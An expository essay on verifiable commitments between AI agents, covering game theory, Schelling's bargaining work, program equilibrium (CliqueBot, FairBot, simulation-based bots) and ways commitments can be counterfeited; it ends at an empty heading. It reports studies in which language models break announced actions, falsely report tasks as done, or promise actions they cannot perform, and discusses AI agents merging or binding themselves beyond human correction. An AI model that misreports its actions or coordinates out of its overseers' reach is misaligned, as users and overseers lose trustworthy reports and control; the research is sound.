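# Verifiable commitments between AI agents and how they can be counterfeited

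## What a commitment is and what has to be checked

A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own future actions that it cannot later undo at will. A commitment is verifiable if another party can check, before relying on it, what it requires and whether it binds the agent. Economists and military strategists have studied commitments by people, firms and governments for decades. The subject now also includes AI agents, which are programs that use tools to act for a principal (a person, company or other agent). These agents already make payments, book services and send documents. Two agents that deal with each other may have different owners and be unable to see each other's reasoning, so a written agreement gives each little assurance that the other will comply. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that instructions, policies and the terms of a deal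 are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply.

A commitment is useful because of how the other agent responds to it. The agent making the commitment can therefore gain by getting that response while staying free to break its promise. A counterfeit commitment allows this because it passes the other agent's check even though nothing ensures the promised behaviour.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

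Suppose two competing manufacturers, Alder and Birch, buy parts from the same fifty suppliers. Alder has tested half of them and Birch the other half, and their purchasing agents plan to swap results at noon. Each agent can cooperate, by sending its complete results, or defect, by sending a file with nothing useful in it. Each firm wants the other's results and would rather not give a competitor its own. With Alder's payoff first, the numbers are:

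| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. One action strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the other player does, and here defection strictly dominates cooperation. If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if Birch defects, Alder gets 1 or 0. The same holds for Birch. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is one, since a firm that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is also the only one: from mutual cooperation either firm can move up from 3 to 5, and a firm cooperating with a defector can move up from 0 to 1. So both end with 1 although 3 each was available. (Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative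 AI*, use 4 where this table has 5. Only the order of the payoffs matters for the argument so far.)

Repeating the game is the best-known way to sustain cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then defects forever. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, endless cooperation yields a total of 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now yields 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperation holds when γ is at least one half. This helps firms that expect to keep dealing with each other, but not Alder and Birch if they will trade results only once or if one of them is about to leave the market.

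### What binding changes

Now suppose Birch's agent binds itself to send Birch's complete results if Alder's complete results have arrived by noon, and otherwise to send nothing useful. Alder moves first, knowing that it will get 3 if it cooperates, because Birch will then cooperate too, and 1 if it defects, because Birch will then defect. Alder therefore cooperates, and Birch also gets 3 instead of 1, so Birch has gained by giving up some of its freedom. The condition is essential because if Birch had bound itself to send its results no matter what, Alder would have defected, getting 5 and leaving Birch with 0.

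Without the binding, Birch's agent can announce the same rule and still be free to break it. Once Alder's results arrive, Birch would get 3 for keeping its word and 5 for breaking it, so it breaks it. Alder can foresee this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects. Economists call messages like Birch's announcement, which don't change the payoffs or bind anyone, cheap talk.

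Language models often treat announcements as cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly announced action in six one-shot games, then let each model choose its actual move privately. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the models had not chosen the announcements, this figure is a poor guide to how often an agent breaks its own word. A ten-round companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. This mismatch created a payoff gap in the first round that lasted to the end.

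An agent can also fail to keep a promise without being tempted to break it, because its set-up gives it no way to carry the promise out. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow may have no means of running tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests for some later action. Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about their runtime, failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising what they could not do or by reporting it as already done. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. It avoided failure mostly by declining or asking questions, and it still sometimes promised an action without making the tool call that would have arranged it. If Birch's agent replies "we will send our results at noon" and no process exists that will run at noon, Alder suffers the same loss as if the agent had lied.

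### Schelling on commitment

The classic account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for game-theoretic work on conflict and cooperation. The central paradox of his *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read, and then seeing it confirmed over five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

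His main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and he only has to show it to the seller to be believed.

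The buyer does have to show the seller his commitment. Schelling insists that a commitment the other side cannot see and understand gives up flexibility for nothing. He points out that the seller in his example can still undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A commitment also loses credibility if the other side can see that the committed party has left itself room for judgement.

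Much of the essay is about getting a larger share or making a threat believable. The cooperative use of commitment is the promise, which Schelling thinks is necessary whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. One of his games has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He notes that if one party moves first, only the other needs to bind itself, as Birch did above, but if both move at once, both need enforceable promises. The need for enforceable promises is also why textbooks count the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. When no binding promise is available, the parties can divide the deal into small pieces, so that neither ever risks more than one piece. Alder and Birch could exchange results one supplier at a time, although the exchange for the last supplier would still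 be a one-shot dilemma.

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Who could commit, and how, depended on local institutions.

### Could software do better?

Some writers expected AI systems to have the general method that people lack. Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) gives an early version of the argument. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, and pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, or they can merge, and accept the costs of running a larger organisation. Dai suggested that merging might suit two AIs much better than it suits firms, because the AIs could create a third AI to pursue their joint aims. Conitzer and Oesterheld base their case on ordinary properties of software. People routinely copy programs, so an agent may face a copy or near-copy of itself. An agent can also read another's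 source code, or run it to see what it does. In a program equilibrium, programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

AI agents also need verifiable commitments because the substitutes humans rely on transfer badly to them. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person answerable for a breach, though its owners may be liable. Even a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care about breaking it, and compensation cannot undo every harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) identifies the inability to commit as a key reason why rational parties miss cooperative outcomes, and proposes remedies that include connecting agents to existing devices such as escrow (money held until a condition is met). By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had included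 binding mechanisms for agents' promises among its recommended controls.

The fullest sceptical treatment is Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Early discussions pictured AI systems with compact, readable designs, but modern systems consist of large, hard-to-interpret sets of learned parameters. Reading such a system's code may reveal as little as examining a brain, and after years of trying, researchers still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Separately trained AI systems also lack people's shared evolutionary history and their adaptations for judging one another. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be perfectly readable could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand, where an inspector would not look.

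Leskelä allows that commitment may still be possible. Capable systems might redesign themselves to be transparent if being trusted brought enough benefit. They might also jointly build a more powerful arbitrator to judge their intentions, though building one would take considerable resources. Much depends on how the resources needed to hide an intention compare with those needed to detect it, and nobody knows that ratio for future systems.

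The sceptical argument is strong against any plan to read an agent's intentions, but weaker against a plan to bind a small, simple piece of software that controls what the agent can do. Leskelä grants that outsiders can tell unambiguously what a simple automatic device will do, but objects that few interesting agreements can be built into such devices and that a clever agent may still arrange the surroundings in its own favour. Making commitment easier would also make threats more effective. Leskelä finds it partly reassuring that a victim can refuse to take part in a burdensome process of verifying a threat, whereas a trading partner has every reason to help verify a promise.

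### Hashes and digital signatures

Almost every mechanism for verifiable commitment uses two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives an entirely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can find two different files with the same hash in any practical amount of computing time.

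A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the private key and the file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key for exactly that file. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible.

Suppose Birch writes its conditional rule as a short program, signs it and publishes it with its hash. The hash lets Alder confirm that the file its engineers reviewed on Monday is identical to the one Birch refers to on Tuesday, and the signature shows that the holder of Birch's key signed it. But these checks can't detect any of the counterfeits described below, because in each one the hash matches and the signature is valid.

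### Four things to check

Alder has to establish that the rule means what it appears to mean, that what was inspected is what will act, that nobody can change or override the rule afterwards, and that whoever reports the triggering facts will do so truthfully. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists similar difficulties for code-based commitments: code that one party cannot fully inspect, code that someone modifies after inspection, and incomplete information.

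A commitment can be counterfeited through its wording alone, without any tampering. Birch's program promises "complete results", but a definition deep in the file counts a result as complete if it contains the supplier's name and the test date. Alder sends twenty-five sets of measurements and gets back twenty-five names and dates, which satisfies the rule. This is a worse form of Schelling's loophole because it is hidden, and Alder would have given the commitment less weight if it had seen the loophole. Precise language helps, but Ciliberto and colleagues warn that formally writing down what the parties intend is a substantial task, and that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. If the "rule" is only a disposition in a language model's parameters, Alder has no wording to examine.

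Suppose instead that the published program is honest and clear, but Birch's server runs a different one. The hash identifies the file Alder read but doesn't show which file the server has loaded, so Alder still does not know whether it read a true copy of the running program. Leskelä's worry about the surroundings also applies here. The honest program might be running while another process, which Birch set up earlier, swaps the outgoing file for an empty one. Alder would then have inspected only one part of the system that determines what is sent.

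A check can also miss changes made later. The right program is running when Alder checks, but Birch's administrator can still install updates and does so at five to twelve, after Alder has received the results. As with the buyer's bet, someone was able to grant a release. According to *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), users of a commitment device need assurance about how a commitment keeps its integrity after deployment. Language models offer little such assurance on their own. In the tests reported in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them they were released, but smaller models kept promises even after the party they had promised had released them.

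Commitments between AI agents conflict with the wish to keep those agents under human control. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* raises this problem for mergers, since an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one that they can't. Promises have the same problem, because if Birch's managers can correct their agent at any moment, they can also make it abandon its agreement with Alder.

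Finally, the rule depends on whether Alder's results have arrived, and the program gets this information from a mail gateway that Birch operates. If the gateway falsely reports that nothing came, the program will follow its rule and send nothing, even though its wording is plain, the right copy is running and nobody has tampered with it. Birch has a similar worry, because Alder could send invented measurements that look complete enough to trigger the rule. Schelling saw that parties often cannot observe what they care about and have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman based on sales because it cannot measure effort. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract appoint an expert in advance and treat its verdict as the truth. The expert could be a particular model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Alder and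 Birch could likewise name an outside laboratory to confirm that each file holds genuine measurements. Both would then depend on the laboratory being honest and on neither firm being able to influence it.

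## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Birch's conditional promise worked because Alder moved first. If both firms must send their files at the same moment, neither can wait to see what the other does, so, as Schelling noted, both need enforceable promises. Two promises of the form "we will cooperate if you do" don't obviously help, since each action depends on the other and neither comes first. Game theorists solve this by having each firm write a program that reads the other firm's program and then acts on its own firm's behalf. Each firm's action can then depend on the other firm's commitment, which is written in code before either firm acts.

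### Program games

Suppose Alder submits a program P and Birch a program Q. Each program receives the other's text and returns an action in the base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps after drawing some random numbers. Write P(Q) for the action that P returns on reading Q, and U for Alder's payoff (its average payoff, if the programs randomise). The pair is a program equilibrium if

U(P(Q), Q(P)) ≥ U(P′(Q), Q(P′)) for every program P′ that Alder could submit,

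and if the same holds for Birch. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs.

P′ appears twice on the right-hand side. Birch's program reads whatever Alder submits, so when Alder changes its program, Birch's action may also change. In the ordinary game, defection could earn Alder 5 only because Alder could switch to it while Birch's move stayed the same.

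Some programs run forever without returning an action, so the definition needs a rule for them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) either admits only programs that are certain to stop or treats running forever as a default action such as defection.

Several people had the idea independently. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the economist Ken Binmore considered players in the 1980s that were computing machines and exchanged encodings of their own programs before a game, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Ariel Rubinstein presented the same solution in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz did so in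 the 2004 paper that named program equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, but does not credit McAfee.

Commerce has long used cruder conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts, in which each party's commitment is conditional on the other's, and shops' promises to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes such a promise, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for all of them, so their cooperation may harm customers.

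In AXRP's February 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code it uses to divide its donations. Trading algorithms are a poor fit for this approach, because their owners mostly compete for a fixed sum and would rather keep the code secret.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all arrived at the same very short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It can compare its input with its own text because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code.

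If both firms submit CliqueBot, each program finds a match, both cooperate, and each firm gets 3. If Alder submits a program with any other text, Birch's program defects, and Alder gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Switching therefore lowers Alder's payoff by at least 2, and the same is true for Birch. Alder cannot get 5, because Birch's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and that copy also cooperates.

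So the firms can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce an agreement. Cooperation is not guaranteed, however, because reading code adds good equilibria without removing the bad one. If both firms submit a program that always defects (DefectBot), neither can gain by changing its own program, and each gets 1 as before.

### The folk theorem

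Tennenholtz's main result, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. The payoffs are *feasible* if the players can produce them on average by each choosing actions independently, possibly at random. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when all the others choose their actions to hold it down. Alder's minimax payoff is 1, because the worst Birch can do is defect, and Alder's best reply is to defect too.

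The reasoning extends the CliqueBot argument. The firms write a single program that assigns each of them a part in the agreed outcome. If the other firm's program has the same text, the program plays its firm's part. Otherwise, it plays whatever action hurts the other firm most. A firm that deviates therefore gets at most its minimax payoff, and the agreed outcome already gave it at least that much. Conversely, no equilibrium can give Alder less than 1, because Alder can guarantee itself 1 by submitting DefectBot.

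This allows some very lopsided deals. On AXRP, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. If Alder is the partial cooperator, it gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and Birch gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Birch accepts this because it would get only 1 without a deal. With these payoffs, Alder could cooperate as little as one time in three before Birch would do just as well by refusing the deal. The theorem doesn't determine which of these deals the firms will reach, or how two programmers who have never spoken would settle on the same one.

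The name "folk theorem" comes from similar results about repeated games, which use the same two conditions. The grim trigger strategy punishes a defector in later rounds, whereas CliqueBot can punish one in a single-round game because it detects the deviation in the other program's code before it acts.

### One extra space

If Birch's programmer types an extra space in CliqueBot, the program still follows the same rule, but its text no longer matches Alder's. Both programs defect, and both firms' payoffs drop from 3 to 1. Adding a comment or reordering the clauses ("if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate") has the same effect. The programs will also defect if they are written in different programming languages, even if the two programmers agree on everything else.

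Firms that can talk beforehand might agree on a text and copy it carefully, but people usually write programs separately, at different times, and for purposes more complicated than one Prisoner's Dilemma. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody has to decide in advance which programs are worth cooperating with, and the program can't work this out for any text missing from the list.

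A looser text comparison can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A text check strict enough to be safe rejects honest partners whose code differs by a single space, but a looser check may accept counterfeits. Later work has therefore tried to check what the other program *does*.

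### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A proof here is a formal, machine-checkable derivation from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can describe how any program runs. Adding a space to the other program's code doesn't change what the program does, so in principle it doesn't affect what FairBot can prove about it.

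FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and if the axioms are sound, nobody can prove a false statement from them. FairBot therefore defects against any program that defects against it.

The outcome is much harder to predict when two FairBots face each other. Alder's program has to prove that Birch's will cooperate, but Birch's will cooperate only if it proves that Alder's will. That depends on what Alder's can prove about Birch's, and so on without end. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs will defect.

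The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, but nearly everyone at first expects them to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of some 100 computer science graduate students and faculty predicted defection, even after discussing the question in small groups.

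#### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If □S means "there is a proof of the statement S", the theorem is that whenever the axioms prove "□S implies S", they also prove S.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that they can also prove. For example, if they could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", they could also prove that 0 = 1. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove this conditional, which is equivalent to their own consistency. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is closely related to Löb's.

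For the two FairBots, let A be the statement that Alder's program cooperates and B the statement that Birch's does. Barasz and colleagues' argument then runs:

1. Alder's code says that □B implies A, and Birch's code says that □A implies B. The axioms prove both, since both follow directly from the code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
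3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each search finds what it needs, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues explain the idea in words. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. A machine can check that proof, so the axioms also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and they do cooperate when such a proof exists. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is Ψ itself, so the reasoning is a proof of Ψ, and both programs therefore cooperate.

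#### What the program looks for

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players, so it would work equally well with cooperation and defection swapped. Critch and colleagues consider a program that looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Given enough room to search, two copies of this program prove that they will both defect, and they do, even though two copies of FairBot, which defects by default, cooperate.

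The authors think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and letting each other see how they work could then set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. The authors suggest that an institution about to reveal its workings should first adopt FairBot's rule of cooperating once it can tell that the other side will. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a joint statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would give each side the knowledge that its own policies require before it cooperates, without enforcing anything.

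A variant of FairBot cooperates for reasons that are easier to follow. It searches for a proof that *if it cooperates*, the other program will cooperate too. When it faces an exact copy of itself, both halves of that conditional are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. If the copy contains an extra space, the program only has to prove that the space doesn't change the copy's behavior. If the axioms are sound, it finds no proof of the conditional against a defector, so it defects.

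#### An objection from cause and effect

No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, even if the two programs run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. Suppose Alder and Birch both run FairBot this way. By the time Birch's program prints, Alder's has finished its proof and Birch's answer cannot affect it, so Birch would seem to gain if its program printed "defect" at that point. Critch, who discusses this case, replies that this is logically impossible. Alder's program has proved what Birch's program will print, so a program that printed "defect" would be a different program, and Alder's would have found no such proof about it.

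Here the code determines what Birch's agent does, whereas in the previous section the agent had only announced what it would do and could break its word once Alder's results arrived. Anyone who agrees that Birch should choose a program in advance, knowing that Alder's program will read it, can accept the result. The remaining dispute is about what counts as the best decision when someone else can already read what it will be. This resembles Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in decision theory.

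#### Programs with limited time

No real program can search through all possible proofs, since the search might never end. Critch therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. If k is tiny, FairBot defects even against a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot), because any proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k characters. The question is whether Löbian cooperation still works when k is large but finite.

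Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limit is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for the purpose. Let S(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, if S(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then S(k) is true. Then, provided f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, the axioms prove S(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem applies to FairBots when S(k) is the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other".

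The two programs don't need to have the same search limit or even the same design. Critch calls a program *fair* if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, using a search limit that increases with the length of the other program's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other once both limits are above some threshold. Critch and colleagues also describe programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q and, if they find one, cooperate with probability q themselves. When two of these programs meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

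One practical objection is that a program that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Programs with less in common would need better search methods, like those in existing proof software. In 2022, Critch and colleagues guessed that this could be made to work on an ordinary computer, but left it as an open problem.

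A deeper difficulty is that it must be possible to prove things about the other program. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because FairBot rewards programs whose cooperation others can verify, and doesn't reward code too tangled to verify. Clear code might spread in a population with many FairBots. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. On AXRP, Oesterheld and his host, Daniel Filan, treat the proof-based results partly as a metaphor for agents that have good but unproven beliefs about each other, and Filan isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

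#### Should it exploit a program that always cooperates?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but its second proof needs an extra axiom. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will never find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. That requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

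Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program reading CooperateBot's code might then be inside a simulation run by the second program, and if it defected there, the second program would defect against it. In a tournament full of hastily written entries, he would still exploit the simple cooperators.

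### Cooperating by simulation

A program can also predict what another will do by running it. In the simplest version, Alder's program runs Birch's with Alder's code as the input, then copies the result. This works if only one of the programs does it, but if both do, each keeps running the other and neither ever returns an answer.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the loop by adding one line. With a small probability ε, the resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program with FairBot's code as input and copies what that program does.

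If ε is 0.05 and both firms submit the program, Alder's copy cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Birch's copy, which also has a 0.05 chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise starts a new run of Alder's. Each run therefore has a 0.05 chance of being the last, so the expected number of runs is 1/0.05 = 20, including Alder's original run. The chance of more than 100 runs is below 1%. The last run always returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies that answer, so both programs always cooperate and both firms get 3.

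Suppose Birch submits DefectBot instead. Alder's program cooperates without running a simulation 5% of the time, and Birch then gets 5. The other 95% of the time, it simulates DefectBot, which defects, so Alder's program defects too and Birch gets 1. Birch's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

Occasional defection doesn't help Birch either. If Birch's program defects at random one time in ten, the simulation will sometimes show a defection, and Birch averages about 2.91. With the payoffs in the table, rare defection raises Birch's average once ε exceeds one third, which limits how large ε can be. (Oesterheld's bound is two thirds, for a game in which a successful defector gets 4 instead of 5.) Making ε smaller leaves less to exploit but lengthens the chain: at ε = 0.01 a constant defector gets only 1.04, but the expected number of runs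 rises to 100.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the rounds take place only inside the simulations. The same construction turns other repeated-game strategies into programs for a game played once, and the programs keep the properties of the original strategies, including how far an opponent can exploit them. However, it only works for strategies that react to the opponent's last move, which excludes grim trigger because that strategy has to remember every earlier round.

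The main advantage of simulation is that it works on programs that aren't readable, such as a neural network that nobody can prove anything about. On AXRP, Filan objects that the long back-and-forth is wasteful, whereas a FairBot only has to find its proof. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could detect this and skip most of the runs.

### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

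Oesterheld showed in 2022 that repairing the extra-space problem doesn't create new cliques, with proof-searching programs on one side and simulating programs on the other. Such a split would have limited the usefulness of a repair.

Suppose Alder submits FairBot and Birch submits the ε-grounded program. Birch's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, Birch's program will too. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Birch's program will. Therefore, if there is a proof that Birch's program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

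The same is true of every pairing among FairBot, its conditional variant, the ε-grounded program and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot. PrudentBot must be relaxed because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with any program, even DefectBot. At ε = 0.05, PrudentBot has to accept a program that defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these four programs.

### More than two players

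With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and those start 3.6 more. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program skips simulation with probability ε below one half, the chance that the process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% for ε = 0.05.

In some games, a program only needs to simulate one other player, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can punish everyone by defecting, without knowing who started it. It fails in games where the punishment has to fall on a particular player, because if a simulation shows Birch defecting, Birch may only be punishing somebody else.

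Cooper and colleagues solve this by having all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts at once. If it is further down, the program simulates every program, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more top entries removed. All the simulations then end at the same entry, however many there are. A program cannot detect how many entries have been removed, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation and behave better there than in the real game. Programs that store results instead of recomputing them also have a finite expected running time.

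With the shared list, simulating programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, which are nearly all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. However, the players need to coordinate more. Filan points out that the world has many public sources of randomness and many ways of reading them, and Oesterheld accepts that the players have to agree on which to use. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still stop, but they no longer correspond neatly to repeated games.

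Without a shared list, simulation can't sustain every outcome that exact copying can. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any grab the gold, the cooperators get nothing and each grabber gets 14, except that if all three grab, only the first two in a fixed order get 14. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

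Suppose the first pirate's program grabs with probability 3/4, using its own random numbers. The other two can simulate it, but each simulation uses different random numbers, so each shows a grab only 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond by grabbing too, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot fix this without shared randomness. Shared randomness is unnecessary only in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

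### Private information

So far each player has known the payoffs, but often one side knows something that the other doesn't and would be worse off if it simply revealed it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little for a strong country to accept, and a strong second country will fight. Both are then harmed by a war that they could have avoided with a better-informed offer.

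The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also learn the location of its weak point, and the first country could then attack that point by surprise. Without an inspection, the first country has to guess between two locations and won't risk a surprise attack. So the second country keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though the second country had a way to prove its strength.

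It would help if an agent could commit to disclosing information only to a partner whose own commitment rules out misusing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on *commitment games*, in which players submit abstract devices that respond to each other much as programs respond to each other's code. In their version, the devices also decide which players to share private information with. If every device is the agreed one, they all disclose and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player. In another folk theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the achievable payoffs in these games are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least what it could expect under punishment, given what it privately knows. These include every efficient outcome, which can be unachievable in other settings when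 players hold private information.

Devices that require an exact match have CliqueBot's weakness, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a simulating version similar to Oesterheld's program. It discloses and cooperates if the others do so in simulation, and shared random numbers make all the simulations stop together. It is slightly exploitable because it sometimes discloses or cooperates without checking. A deviating player can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 11% of that payoff at ε = 0.05 and 2% at ε = 0.01.

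When an agent shares its code, the other side may be able to read the secret directly from the program. The authors suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data. They also suggest a sealed environment in which copies of the agents inspect each other and report only what their commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that a device has refused to disclose, the environment deletes everything inside it. The authors worry that developers who work separately will build devices that can't recognise each other, particularly if an agent's commitments exist only in the parameters of a neural network.

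### The code that acts

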